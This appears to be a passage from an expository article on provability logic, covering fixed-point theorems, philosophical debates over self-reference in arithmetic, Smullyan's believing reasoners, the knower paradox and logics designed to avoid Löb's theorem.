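2. Find a fixed point Hᵢ of that formula by the same method. If no boxed part contains p any longer, the formula is its own fixed point.
3. The fixed point of A(p) is B(□C₁(H₁), ..., □Cₖ(Hₖ)).

For example, take □p → □¬p, which we can read as "if I am provable, I am also refutable". Replacing □p by ⊤ leaves ⊤ → □¬p, which is equivalent to □¬p and has the fixed point □⊥. So H₁ is □⊥. Replacing □¬p by ⊤ leaves □p → ⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤, so H₂ is ⊤. The fixed point is □H₁ → □¬H₂, or

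□□⊥ → □⊥.

In arithmetic, this means that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent. It is true, but PA does not prove it.

To see why the method works, let p satisfy p ↔ A(p) throughout a finite model. We need to show that □Cᵢ(Hᵢ) and □Cᵢ(p) have the same truth value at every world w. If they do, Step 3 gives a formula equivalent to A(p), and hence to p.

Suppose □Cᵢ(Hᵢ) is true at w. Then it is true at every world that w sees, so at all these worlds we can replace ⊤ with □Cᵢ(Hᵢ) in the equation for Hᵢ, which gives Hᵢ ↔ A(Hᵢ). By uniqueness, Hᵢ and p agree at w and at every world that w sees, so □Cᵢ(p) is true at w.

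Suppose instead that □Cᵢ(Hᵢ) is false at w. Among w and the worlds it sees, choose a last world v where □Cᵢ(Hᵢ) is false. Then □Cᵢ(Hᵢ) is true at every world v sees, so by the previous argument Hᵢ and p agree at those worlds. Therefore □Cᵢ(p) is false at v. It is also false at w, because a boxed formula that is true at w is true at every world w sees.

There are many other proofs. De Jongh's first proof already used possible worlds, though Sambin recalls that its approach was totally different. In 2009, Luca Alberucci and Alessandro Facchini gave a proof using the modal μ-calculus, a logic with an operator for fixed points.

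### Calculating with ranks

If A(p) contains no letter except p, we can find H without any substitutions. The value of p at each rank depends only on its values at lower ranks, so we can fill in a table from rank 0 upwards. For ¬□p it begins:

| Rank | □p | ¬□p, and so p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |
| 3 | false | true |

At rank 0, □p is true, so p is false. This makes □p false at every higher rank, so p is true there. The formula ¬□⊥ has the same values in the earlier table of ranks, so it is the fixed point.

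Each boxed formula is true at rank 0, and once it becomes false it stays false at all higher ranks. If no boxed formula in A(p) changes its truth value from one rank to the next, none changes later, because the same calculation repeats. So if A(p) has k different boxed subformulas, there are at most k changes, and we can stop at rank k because the value of p is constant from there onwards.

The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at rank n, so we can build H from formulas of this form. If p is true at only finitely many ranks, H is the disjunction of the formulas for those ranks. Otherwise, H is the negation of the disjunction for the ranks where p is false. For □p → □¬p, the values of p at ranks 0 to 3 are true, false, true and true. So H is the negation of □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥, which is equivalent to the solution □□⊥ → □⊥ found before.

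Smoryński solved this special case before de Jongh proved the full theorem. When A(p) contains other letters, rank is no longer enough.

### Sentences that refer to each other

The theorem also covers systems of equations pᵢ ↔ Aᵢ(p₁, ..., pₙ), for i = 1, ..., n. If the letters p₁, ..., pₙ occur only inside boxes in every Aᵢ, then there are formulas H₁, ..., Hₙ, containing none of these letters, that solve all the equations together, and they are unique up to provable equivalence. To find them, we solve the first equation for p₁, treating the other letters as fixed, and substitute the solution into the other equations, which then no longer contain p₁. We do the same for p₂ and so on, then substitute back to remove the remaining letters from the earlier solutions. *On the Provability Logic of HA* (2022) uses an induction of this kind to prove the result for an intuitionistic version of G.

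For example, let p mean that q is not provable, and let q mean that p is provable:

- p ↔ ¬□q
- q ↔ □p

Substituting □p for q in the first equation gives p ↔ ¬□□p. By the recipe for one box, with □p as C(p), the solution is ¬□□⊥. So q is □¬□□⊥, which is true only at rank 0 and is therefore equivalent to □⊥. In arithmetic, p means that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, and q means that PA is inconsistent. Although p is true and q is false, PA can neither prove nor refute either.

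Uniqueness sometimes lets us avoid the calculation. Suppose p and q each mean that the other is not provable, so that p ↔ ¬□q and q ↔ ¬□p. Exchanging p and q leaves the system unchanged, so by uniqueness they are equivalent. Each is therefore equivalent to its own unprovability, and hence to ¬□⊥. The same technique later determines the outcome of games between agents whose actions depend on what they can prove about each other.

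Systems also provide another way to solve an equation with several boxes. For p ↔ (□p → □¬p), write x for □p and y for □¬p, so that p is equivalent to x → y. Then

- x ↔ □(x → y)
- y ↔ □¬(x → y)

Each right side begins with a box, so we can solve each equation for its letter by replacing that letter with ⊤ on the right. The first gives x ↔ □(⊤ → y), or x ↔ □y. The second then becomes y ↔ □¬(□y → y), whose solution is □¬(□⊤ → ⊤), or □⊥. So x is □□⊥, and p is □□⊥ → □⊥, as before. *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (2026) uses a similar strategy for logics with two provability operators. It cites Bekić's theorem for the general principle that a system can be solved one equation at a time.

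### Letters outside boxes

If p also occurs outside the boxes in A(p), the truth value of A(p) at a world can depend on the truth value of p at that same world. The induction on rank then no longer works, and a fixed point may not exist or may not be unique.

The equation p ↔ ¬p has no solution, because no formula has the same truth value as its own negation at any world. The diagonal lemma does not produce a sentence equivalent to its own negation either, because by Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula expresses "the sentence with code x is not true". Every formula is a solution of the equation p ↔ p.

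In a system of equations, it is not enough for each letter to be modalised in its own equation. In the system p ↔ q and q ↔ ¬p, neither letter occurs on the right side of its own equation, but together the equations imply the contradiction p ↔ ¬p.

A less obvious failure of uniqueness is

p ↔ (p ∧ ¬□p),

which we can read as "I am true but not provable". ⊥ is a solution, since both sides are then false. ¬□⊥ is another, because G proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥. So one solution is a contradiction and the other is the consistency statement, and the equation does not determine which of them p is.

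The equation for "I am true but not provable" at least has solutions, and a result of Visser's explains why. An occurrence of p is positive if it is inside an even number of negations, counting the left side of an implication as a negation. Visser proved that A(p) has a fixed point in G if every occurrence of p outside the boxes is positive. Ghari adds that if the occurrences inside the boxes are positive too, one of the fixed points is minimal, meaning that it implies all the others. Visser's condition is not necessary for a fixed point to exist, since p ∨ ¬p has the fixed point ⊤ although its second occurrence of p is not positive. Arbital lists finding a necessary condition as an open problem.

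## Whether a provable equivalence is self-reference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the fixed-point theorem as showing, in essence, that "self-reference is not really necessary". The argument for this reading has two premises:

1. The theorems about a Gödel sentence p use only the fact that PA proves p ↔ ¬□p.
2. All sentences that satisfy this equivalence are provably equivalent to each other.

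Whether PA can prove a sentence therefore does not depend on how, or whether, the sentence refers to itself.

For Gödel sentences in PA, both premises are true. The proofs of the incompleteness theorems used only the equivalence, and the second premise is an instance of the uniqueness theorem. But it does not follow that a sentence p means "I am not provable" when PA proves p ↔ ¬□p, or that such equivalences can replace self-reference for properties other than provability.

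### Solutions that do not mention themselves

PA proves 0 = 0, so by D1 it also proves □(0 = 0), and hence 0 = 0 ↔ □(0 = 0). This makes 0 = 0 a Henkin sentence by our definition, although it is just an equation between numbers. Halbach and Visser remark that Henkin was clearly not asking about such sentences. Similarly, ¬□⊥ satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, but it is a statement about ⊥, not about itself.

In *Reference in Arithmetic*, Picollo uses the name "naïve view" for the idea that a sentence A refers to itself, and ascribes the property C to itself, whenever A ↔ C(⌜A⌝) is provable. Hannes Leitgeb noticed that on this view every sentence refers to itself, because any sentence A is logically equivalent to ⌜A⌝ = ⌜A⌝ ∧ A, which has the form C(⌜A⌝).

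The naïve view is less trivial for a particular property, because not every sentence is equivalent to its own provability. But let U(x) mean that x codes a sentence beginning with "for all". PA refutes both 0 = 1 and U(⌜0 = 1⌝), so it proves that they are equivalent. The naïve view would then oddly imply that 0 = 1 ascribes to itself the property of beginning with "for all".

*On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* nevertheless uses "says about itself" in this sense to classify predicates. A predicate is self-fulfilling if it is true of every sentence that ascribes it to itself, and self-falsifying if it is true of none of them. Decidability is self-fulfilling. If PA proves p ↔ (□p ∨ □¬p), then it proves □p → p, so by Löb's theorem it proves p. Refutability is self-falsifying, because if PA proves p ↔ □¬p, then p is provably equivalent to □⊥, which PA does not refute. The predicate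 U is neither, since PA proves p ↔ U(⌜p⌝) both when p is 0 = 1 and when p is ∀x (x = x), but only the second begins with "for all".

### Sentences that contain their own names

A stricter test is the Kreisel–Henkin criterion, which Halbach and Visser extracted from the exchange between Kreisel and Henkin. A sentence ascribes C to itself if it has the form C(t), where t is a term without variables and the theory proves t = ⌜C(t)⌝, so the sentence must contain a name of itself. The sentence 0 = 0 fails this test because its only term denotes 0, which is not the code of a sentence.

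To construct sentences that pass, we add a function symbol for the operation diag, which substitutes a formula's own code into the formula. Let c be the code of the formula C(diag(x)). Substituting c for x gives the sentence C(diag(c)), so the term diag(c) denotes the code of the sentence that contains it.

The sentence B we constructed for the diagonal lemma contains no such term. It has the form "some v is diag(a) and has property C". Picollo argues that B nevertheless refers to itself, because quantifiers can refer too. On her account, "some x is F and G" refers to everything that is F, and B is the only thing that is diag(a). She accepts that a sentence with an unrestricted quantifier, such as ∀x (x = x), then refers to every sentence, including itself. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, mention the same example as a difficulty and consider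 only reference by terms.

Terms also refer to more than we might want. The numeral of 90, the code of 0 = 0, contains the numerals of all smaller numbers, so □(0 = 0) mentions every sentence with a code below 90 as well as 0 = 0. Picollo thinks that ignoring some of the terms would lead to worse problems.

Even a sentence that contains its own name may not refer to itself in the way that a person does with "I". Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, a set of slides on two papers he wrote with Visser, recalls an example by the philosopher John Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac in the Stanford library, can say that the man in aisle five, floor six, is in Stanford without realising that he is that man. The term diag(c) resembles the phrase "the man in aisle five, floor six" because it denotes the sentence that contains it without meaning "this sentence".

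### When the structure of the sentence matters

The first premise holds for Gödel sentences because the incompleteness theorems are about provability, and provably equivalent sentences are either both provable or both unprovable, though they can differ in structure.

Heck, in *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* (2007), adds a truth predicate to arithmetic and discusses the sentence "This sentence is true if and only if its right-hand side is not true". The right-hand side is the clause after "if and only if", which denies its own truth. The diagonal lemma gives us a sentence M that is provably equivalent to "M is true if and only if the right-hand side of M is not true". But M is not a biconditional, so it has no right-hand side, and the theory can prove this. We therefore cannot reproduce the informal reasoning, which is about the right-hand side. Heck does obtain a contradiction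 with the usual principle for truth by another route, but calls this a "happy accident".

### Kreisel's predicates

The second premise depends on the derivability conditions. For a formula P(x) to express provability, Kreisel required only that the theory prove P(n) exactly when n is the code of a theorem. The predicate "x ≠ t and Prov(x)", where t names the sentence "t ≠ t and Prov(t)", meets this requirement, and we have seen that it has a refutable Henkin sentence.

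Henkin also suggested a predicate of this kind that gives the opposite answer. Let u be a term that names the sentence "u = u or Prov(u)", and take the predicate "x = u or Prov(x)". The sentence named by u ascribes this predicate to itself and is provable by logic alone.

The answer to Henkin's question therefore depends on the formula for provability, as Kreisel concluded, but it also depends on how we construct the self-referential sentence, as Smoryński was the first to notice. Let us apply the standard construction to the predicate "x ≠ t and Prov(x)". It gives a term s, different from t, that names the sentence

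s ≠ t ∧ Prov(s).

Since s and t name different sentences, PA proves s ≠ t. The whole sentence is therefore equivalent to Prov(s), its own provability in the ordinary sense. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the sentence. So the same predicate has one Henkin sentence that PA proves and another that PA refutes, and both satisfy the Kreisel–Henkin criterion.

Halbach illustrates the difficulty with two labelled sentences:

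- (A) (A) = (A).
- (B) (B) = (A).

(A) is true and (B) is false. We can read both as ascribing to themselves the property of being identical with (A), but we can also read (A) as stating only that it is identical with itself. When a sentence contains its own name several times, we can split it into a name and a predicate in many ways. For n occurrences of the name, Grabmayr and colleagues count 2ⁿ − 1 predicates that the sentence ascribes to itself under the Kreisel–Henkin criterion.

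Allowing only the standard construction does not avoid the problem. Visser found a predicate that satisfies Kreisel's requirement and for which this construction gives a refutable Henkin sentence. The predicate is "x ≠ h and Prov(x)", where h is the code of the Henkin sentence that the standard construction produces from this same predicate. A further use of the diagonal lemma shows that such a predicate exists. According to Halbach, Picollo found another predicate for which the standard construction gives a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute.

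### Changing one code

The coding can have the same effect even if we do not alter the formula Prov(x). Under the prime-power coding, every code is even, because the first symbol always contributes a factor of 2. Odd numbers such as 7 are therefore unused, so we can change the coding in one place and give the sentence Prov(7) the code 7 instead of its old code.

Prov(7) now applies Prov to its own code. But the formula Prov still checks proofs according to the old coding, in which 7 codes nothing, so PA refutes Prov(7), and we again have a refutable Henkin sentence. Kreisel's requirement still holds under the new coding, since Prov(7) is not a theorem and PA does not prove Prov(7). The derivability conditions cannot all hold, because Löb's theorem would then make the sentence provable.

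This slightly simplifies an example by Grabmayr and colleagues. In *Self-Reference Upfront*, Grabmayr and Visser (2023) study codings with built-in self-reference more generally. They suggest that whether arithmetic can express truly self-referential reasoning depends more on the coding than logicians usually believe.

For some properties, even the choice between ordinary codings affects whether the self-referential sentence is true. A sentence that ascribes to itself the property of having an even code is true under the prime-power coding, and PA proves it. If we add 1 to every code, all codes become odd, and PA refutes the corresponding sentence.

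### Excluding rigged examples

Grabmayr and colleagues try to state exactly what is wrong with examples like Kreisel's. They call a method for finding the term t in C(t) uniform if it applies the same sequence of basic steps to every formula C(x). These steps include substituting a term, forming the name of an expression and applying a function symbol. The standard construction is uniform, but Kreisel's is not because it relies on a term that is already in the predicate.

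Uniformity alone is not enough, since under a contrived coding a uniform method can also produce a term that already occurs in the predicate. Grabmayr and colleagues therefore also require that naming not be circular, meaning that an expression must not contain its own name, or the name of an expression that contains its name, and so on. The prime-power coding with ordinary numerals meets this requirement because the name of an expression is always longer than the expression.

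Together, the two requirements exclude Kreisel's trick. If a uniform method produces t from C(x), then t contains a name of an expression in which C(s) occurs, for some term s, or leads to such a name through a chain of other names. If t occurred in C(x), it would also occur in C(s), and the naming would be circular.

But a function symbol can again give a refutable Henkin sentence, with a uniform construction and an ordinary coding. Let f map the code of the unwanted Henkin sentence to 0 and every other number to itself, and use the predicate "f(x) ≠ 0 and Prov(x)". Grabmayr and colleagues accept that their requirements are not definitive.

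### Rosser sentences and other failures of uniqueness

Rosser's predicate R counts a proof of A only if no proof of ¬A comes before it. PA proves 0 = 0 and therefore R(0 = 0), and it refutes 0 ≠ 0 and therefore R(0 ≠ 0). Both 0 = 0 and 0 ≠ 0 thus satisfy p ↔ R(p), as Picollo points out. This is a counterexample to uniqueness, though nobody designed R to produce one. We therefore cannot tell from the equivalence whether a sentence that ascribes R to itself is provable.

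Rosser sentences, which satisfy p ↔ ¬R(p), are all undecidable in PA. In 1979, Guaspari and Solovay showed that whether they are all equivalent to each other depends on the proof predicate. The order of proofs matters because R compares their codes, and D1, D2 and D3 do not fix that order. Halbach and Visser report that Kreisel never found this work convincing and hoped for a natural condition that would settle the question.

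Uniqueness can also hold for one equation and fail for another with the same predicate. Under a predicate defined by Solomon Feferman, a sentence counts as provable only if it follows from a consistent initial part of PA's axioms. Visser showed that this predicate has infinitely many pairwise inequivalent Henkin sentences. Yet Smoryński showed that all its Gödel sentences are equivalent under rather natural assumptions.

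Montagna's 1984 result about predicate provability logic shows a different kind of failure, in which the language of the logic may have no formula without p that solves the equation. Prov still satisfies the derivability conditions, and the short proof of uniqueness from Löb's axiom still works when A(p) contains quantifiers over numbers. The diagonal lemma still gives a sentence of arithmetic with the required property, but without a formula to replace it, we cannot eliminate the self-reference as we did in G.

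### The same equation with truth

If we replace provability with truth in Gödel's equation, we get the Liar, the sentence "this sentence is not true". The Liar gives a more direct proof of Tarski's theorem than the earlier one from Löb's theorem. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝). If PA also proved Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A, it would prove L ↔ ¬L, a contradiction.

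To get a contradiction from p ↔ ¬□p in the same way, we would need both p → □p and □p → p. A Gödel sentence p is equivalent to ¬□⊥, and □p is equivalent to □⊥. So p → □p is equivalent to □⊥, which says that PA is inconsistent, and □p → p is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which says that PA is consistent. PA proves neither. The Gödel sentence yields no contradiction because PA cannot connect a sentence with its provability as a theory of truth connects a sentence with its truth. Reflection and necessitation together are already enough for a contradiction, and this is the source of the paradox of the knower.

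PA has truth predicates for limited classes of sentences. A Σ₁ sentence consists of "there is an x such that" followed by a formula whose quantifiers all have explicit bounds. There is an arithmetical formula Tr₁ such that PA proves Tr₁(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every Σ₁ sentence A. This does not lead to the Liar paradox, because a sentence that denies its own Σ₁-truth is not Σ₁, so the equivalence does not apply to it. Every Σ₁ sentence p satisfies p ↔ Tr₁(⌜p⌝), whether PA proves the sentence, refutes it or does neither.

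Halbach reports that PA refutes the truth teller, the sentence that ascribes Σ₁-truth to itself, if we use the natural truth predicate and a coding in which expressions have larger codes than their parts. Roughly, a sentence satisfies this predicate if some number codes both a witness for the sentence (a number that makes its existential claim true) and a check that the witness works. Such a number is larger than the witness it codes. If the truth teller were true, there would be a least such number for it. But the witness coded by that number would be a smaller number of the same kind, which is impossible.

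Vann McGee observed that provability in the weaker theory IΣ₁ is also a truth predicate for Σ₁ sentences in PA. IΣ₁ proves every true Σ₁ sentence, and PA proves both this fact and reflection for IΣ₁. With this predicate, the standard construction gives a Henkin sentence for IΣ₁, which is provable by Löb's theorem. PA therefore refutes one Σ₁ truth teller and proves another, although it also proves that the two truth predicates agree on every Σ₁ sentence.

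### Which questions the equivalence settles

Halbach distinguishes three choices behind any sentence that ascribes a property to itself: the coding, the formula that expresses the property, and the construction that makes the sentence self-referential. To justify a claim about "the" sentence that does this, we would have to show that the claim holds for all reasonable choices.

For provability, the derivability conditions let us reason about fixed-point sentences without knowing how anyone constructed them. If a predicate satisfies D1, D2 and D3 under a given coding, then all sentences p with p ↔ A(p), where p is modalised in A(p), are equivalent, and G supplies a formula without p that is equivalent to all of them. If the predicate is Prov and this formula contains no sentence letters, G also determines whether PA proves or refutes the sentences. The strange coding of Prov(7) is not a counterexample,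 because Prov violates the conditions under that coding.

The three conditions do not determine what the sentences mean. The predicate "x is the code of a sentence" also satisfies them. With this predicate, a sentence that satisfies p ↔ ¬□p is still equivalent to ¬□⊥, as G requires, but ¬□⊥ now means that ⊥ is not a sentence. This claim has nothing to do with proofs, and PA refutes it, whereas PA cannot refute the Gödel sentences for Prov. Even for Prov, provable equivalence is a poor guide to meaning. Grabmayr and colleagues remark that if it justified speaking of "the Gödel sentence", it would equally justify speaking of "the theorem of Peano arithmetic", since all theorems are provably equivalent.

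Some questions about paradoxes also need a finer notion than equivalence. Visser and Stephen Yablo independently described an infinite list of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are untrue. If one of them were true, all the later ones would be untrue. But the next sentence would then be true, because all the sentences after it would be untrue, which is a contradiction. So every sentence on the list is untrue, but that makes each of them true. No sentence on the list seems to refer to itself, and philosophers disagree about whether the paradox involves self-reference. The naïve view makes this question pointless, because it counts every sentence as self-referential. Picollo developed her account of reference partly so that a later version, for languages with a truth predicate, could be used to answer it.

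## Reasoners who believe sentences about their own beliefs

The derivability conditions do not fix what the box means, so we can also read it as "the reasoner believes that". Raymond Smullyan's *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (1986) compares logicians who believe propositions with mathematical systems that prove them. His puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987) develops the comparison at length. In it, Bp means that the reasoner believes p now or will believe it later.

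### Types of reasoner

*Forever Undecided* sorts reasoners by how much they believe about their own beliefs. Each type from 2 to G in the table also meets the conditions of the types listed above it.

| Reasoner | Condition | Modal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | believes all tautologies, and believes q whenever he believes p and p → q | tautologies, modus ponens |
| Type 2 | believes B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | distribution (D2) |
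| Type 3 | believes Bp whenever he believes p | necessitation (D1) |
| Type 4 | believes Bp → BBp | □A → □□A (D3) |
| Type G | believes B(Bp → p) → Bp | Löb's axiom |
| Modest | believes Bp → p only if he believes p | Löb's rule |
| Reflexive | for every q, believes p ↔ (Bp → q) for some p | a fixed point of □p → q |

The beliefs of a type 1 reasoner are closed under modus ponens, but he may not know this, whereas a type 2 reasoner does. A type 3 reasoner also notices each of his beliefs, and a type 4 reasoner knows that he notices them. Defining a type 5 in the same way would add nothing, because a type 4 reasoner already believes that he meets all the conditions for type 4. He can therefore prove about himself anything that we can prove, by propositional logic, about all type 4 reasoners.

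For a reasoner of type 4, being modest, being reflexive and being of type G are equivalent. If he is reflexive, he is modest by Löb's theorem. If he is modest, he believes Löb's axiom, by the argument used to prove it in PA. If he is of type G, he is reflexive because Bq → q is a fixed point of Bp → q.

Condition D1 is more powerful than necessitation in G. In G, we could box only theorems, so we had to assume both p ↔ ¬□p and its boxed form. A type 3 reasoner notices all his beliefs, including those he got from other people. If he comes to believe p ↔ ¬Bp, he also believes B(p ↔ ¬Bp), so he believes both assumptions.

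### A native who cannot be believed

On an island, every inhabitant is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Let k mean that a certain native is a knight. If the native asserts q, then k ↔ q is true, and a visitor who believes the rules of the island believes it. Suppose that the native says: "You will never believe that I am a knight." The visitor now believes

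k ↔ ¬Bk,

which is the equation for a Gödel sentence.

Suppose the visitor is of type 4 and also believes that he is consistent, which we write as ¬B⊥. He can reason as follows:

1. "If I ever believe that he is a knight, I will believe what he said, that I don't believe he is a knight. But I will also notice that I do believe it. So I will be inconsistent." He now believes Bk → B⊥.
2. "I will never be inconsistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight." He now believes ¬Bk.
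3. "That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight." He now believes k.

Because he notices that he believes k, he also believes Bk, which contradicts his belief in ¬Bk. A consistent type 4 reasoner who believes k ↔ ¬Bk therefore cannot believe in his own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem with "believes" in place of "proves".

If the rules of the island are true and the visitor is consistent, then he never believes k, so the native is a knight. We can conclude this because we assumed that the visitor is consistent, but he cannot, because assuming his own consistency would make him inconsistent. He would then believe everything, including k, and the native would be a knave.

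A less introspective reasoner can become peculiar without becoming inconsistent. *Forever Undecided* calls a reasoner peculiar if he believes some p and also believes that he does not believe p. Suppose a type 1 reasoner believes k ↔ ¬Bk and trusts himself about the native, so that he believes Bk → k. These beliefs imply ¬Bk, and hence k, so he comes to believe both and is peculiar. He need not be inconsistent, because he may never notice that he believes k. A type 3 reasoner would notice, and would become inconsistent. *Forever Undecided* describes it as doubtful that a real person could be peculiar, though no law of logic forbids it.

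The visitor can stop believing the rules of the island, and then he has no reason to believe k ↔ ¬Bk. PA cannot avoid an equivalence of this form, because it proves one by the diagonal lemma. A type G reasoner cannot avoid one either, because he believes ¬B⊥ ↔ ¬B¬B⊥ even if he never meets a native.

The title of *Forever Undecided* refers to the first incompleteness theorem. The book calls a reasoner stable if he believes p whenever he believes Bp, which is the converse of D1. A consistent, stable type 3 reasoner who believes k ↔ ¬Bk never decides whether the native is a knight, by the proof of that theorem. If he is of type G, he also never decides whether he is consistent, and he cannot believe that he is stable. If he did, he would believe BB⊥ → B⊥, then B⊥ by modesty, and then ⊥ by stability.

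### Beliefs that make themselves true

In another puzzle, a type 4 reasoner travels to the island for a cure. His doctor has told him the cure will work if he believes it will. Let C mean that the cure will work. The reasoner trusts his doctor, so he believes BC → C, but he has no evidence for C and no reason to expect he will come to believe it. A native then tells him, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, the cure will work."

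The native may be lying, but the reasoner now believes k ↔ (Bk → C), the self-referential equivalence in the proof of Löb's theorem. He reasons that if he ever believes that the native is a knight, he will believe both Bk → C and Bk, and hence C. According to his doctor, the cure will then work. The native said exactly this, that the cure will work if the reasoner ever believes he is a knight, so the reasoner concludes that the native is a knight and that the cure will work. It will if the doctor was right, but the reasoner believes C either way, and C may be false if the doctor was wrong.

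A reflexive type 4 reasoner doesn't need the native, because he already believes k ↔ (Bk → C) for some k. If someone convinces him that believing p would make p true, he will believe p. The word "modest" is a little misleading for such a reasoner. He never vouches for a belief he doesn't hold, but only because he acquires any belief he vouches for. An ordinary patient, by contrast, could accept what the doctor said and wait to see whether the cure works.

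Some beliefs fulfil themselves without any fixed point. Suppose a type 3 reasoner believes that if he ever believes in his own consistency, he will become inconsistent; that is, he believes B¬B⊥ → B⊥. If he then comes to believe ¬B⊥, he notices that he believes it, so he believes B¬B⊥ and infers B⊥. This contradicts his belief in ¬B⊥, so he becomes inconsistent, as he believed he would.

### From belief to knowledge

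Suppose the native says, "You will never correctly believe that I am a knight." To believe something correctly is to believe it when it is true, so the statement gives k ↔ ¬(k ∧ Bk). The visitor reasons that if the native were a knave, the statement would be false, and the visitor would correctly believe that the native is a knight. The native would then be a knight, which is a contradiction, so the native must be a knight. This reasoning is sound, so the visitor correctly believes its conclusion, which makes the native's statement false.

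According to *Forever Undecided*, if the rules of the island are true, no native can say this to a type 1 reasoner who believes them. The argument does not require the reasoner to know anything about his own beliefs.

The same solution works for knowledge if we treat it as a modal operator K that satisfies distribution, necessitation and the law Kp → p, "whatever is known is true". The equation p ↔ ¬Kp is true whenever p is a truth that the agent does not know, but the agent cannot know the equation. Suppose he does. Given Kp → p, the equation implies p, since if p were false, Kp would be true, and then so would p. He therefore knows p. Since he knows the equation, it is true, and together with p it implies ¬Kp. This contradicts Kp, so the logic T proves ¬K(p ↔ ¬Kp).

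This solution is not available if K is a predicate of sentences in a theory that contains arithmetic. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence p for which the equation is a theorem, and the contradiction follows in a few steps:

1. p ↔ ¬Kp, by the diagonal lemma.
2. Kp → p, because whatever is known is true.
3. p, from lines 1 and 2.
4. Kp, from line 3 by necessitation.
5. ¬p, from lines 1 and 4.

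This is the paradox of the knower, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Grim's *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* describes it as a purified form of the surprise examination, the puzzle about a teacher who announces a test that the class will not expect. The argument works without full necessitation if the agent knows line 2 and knows what follows from it. It also needs very little arithmetic. Tworak's *The Knower Paradox* states that the contradiction arises in any theory that extends Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without induction, and has a knowledge predicate with certain elementary properties.

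Provability logic suggests two ways to avoid the contradiction. In G, line 2 is not a law, so we cannot assert in general that knowledge is true. In G′, line 2 is a law, but necessitation fails, so the agent cannot know every instance of it, and p is true without the agent knowing it. *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria* (De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi, 2023) discusses three solutions of this general kind that Paul Égré had described, one of them based on Solovay's work. *Three solutions to the knower paradox* defends a solution inspired by Smullyan's book, which reads one of the basic provability logics as a logic of knowledge.

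### Operators and predicates

An operator applies to a sentence to form a new sentence, while a predicate applies to a name of a sentence. In 1963, Montague used a version of the knower paradox to argue that necessity should not be a predicate of sentences. Grim (1993) quotes his conclusion that the predicate reading would mean sacrificing "virtually all of modal logic", whereas the operator reading has natural models.

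G has a harmless operator of this kind, ⊡, where ⊡A means "A holds and is provable" and corresponds to correct belief. The operator satisfies ⊡A → A as well as distribution, necessitation and ⊡A → ⊡⊡A. This leads to no contradiction because there is no arithmetical predicate C(x) for which PA proves C(⌜A⌝) ↔ ⊡A for every sentence A. If there were, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence p for which PA proves p ↔ ¬⊡p. PA would then prove p and ¬□p, and by D1 it would also prove □p.

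But an operator is safe only if the language has no other source of fixed points. Perlis (1988) argues in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that a language for commonsense reasoning needs such a source. A reasoner should be able to represent the thought that one of its beliefs is false. This requires quantifying over its beliefs, which may include that thought. The reasoner should also be able to talk about changing the words in a sentence, as when we tell someone that we would have understood if they had said "John" instead of "Mr. Smith". It needs general rules for such changes, so its language must have variables for expressions and a way to assert the result of a substitution. Perlis concludes that modal logics with these resources are as prone to contradiction as theories with predicates.

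This seems right, because the derivation of the knower paradox does not depend on whether K is an operator or a predicate. As we saw, T becomes inconsistent when we add names for fixed points, even though its box is an operator. PA's provability predicate has all the fixed points but causes no contradiction, because PA does not prove reflection for it. The contradiction requires the equation p ↔ ¬Kp, the law Kp → p and some form of necessitation, so we must give up one of them to avoid it.

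Several authors have defended treating knowledge and belief as predicates. Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, claimed that this can be done consistently despite Montague's result. Laan (2025), in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, argued that the paradox does not justify philosophers' relative neglect of the predicate approach.

### Logics designed to avoid Löb's theorem

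Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, keeps Kp → p and looks for another principle to give up. He lists four conditions that together yield Löb's theorem:

- the language has the self-referential sentences ψ ↔ (□ψ → A);
- the box satisfies distribution;
- the box satisfies □A → □□A;
- the logic has the rule of necessitation.

He argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the last three conditions. □A → □□A is an axiom of S4 and a theorem of S5. If we add the first condition, then Löb's theorem holds for K. Since these logics also have Kp → p for every p, the agent would then know every sentence, and so every sentence would be true.

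The usual logic of belief, KD45, also becomes inconsistent once it has fixed points, even though it lacks the axiom Bp → p. KD45 is D4, the logic of consistent belief, plus the axiom ¬Bp → B¬Bp, and we saw earlier that D4 with fixed points is already inconsistent.

Ahrenbach therefore proposes two logics that contain both K and B but in which an agent who believes or knows something need not believe or know that he does. In both logics, K and B satisfy distribution, the rule of necessitation holds, what is known is true and believed, and the agent's beliefs are consistent. The logics differ in one further axiom, which relates belief to knowledge:

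- In the "reasonable" logic, Bp → ¬B¬Kp. If the agent believes p, he does not believe that he fails to know p.
- In the "supported" logic, Bp → ¬K¬Kp. If the agent believes p, he does not know that he fails to know p.

Ahrenbach rejects the stronger axiom Bp → BKp, under which the agent would believe that all his beliefs are knowledge. Since knowledge implies belief, that axiom would bring back Bp → BBp. To show that Löb's axiom fails for B in his logics, he uses a model in which a world w sees a world v, v sees only itself, and p is false at v. Bp is false at v, so Bp → p is true there. Therefore, at w, B(Bp → p) is true but Bp is false.

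These logics avoid Löb's theorem but not the knower paradox, which can be derived without Kp → KKp. The derivation uses only the equivalence p ↔ ¬Kp, the law Kp → p and necessitation for K, and both logics have the last two. If an agent's language contains every self-referential sentence, as Ahrenbach assumes, then his logics are inconsistent too. They meet his definition of "Löb-safe" only because it requires just that at least one of the four conditions fail.

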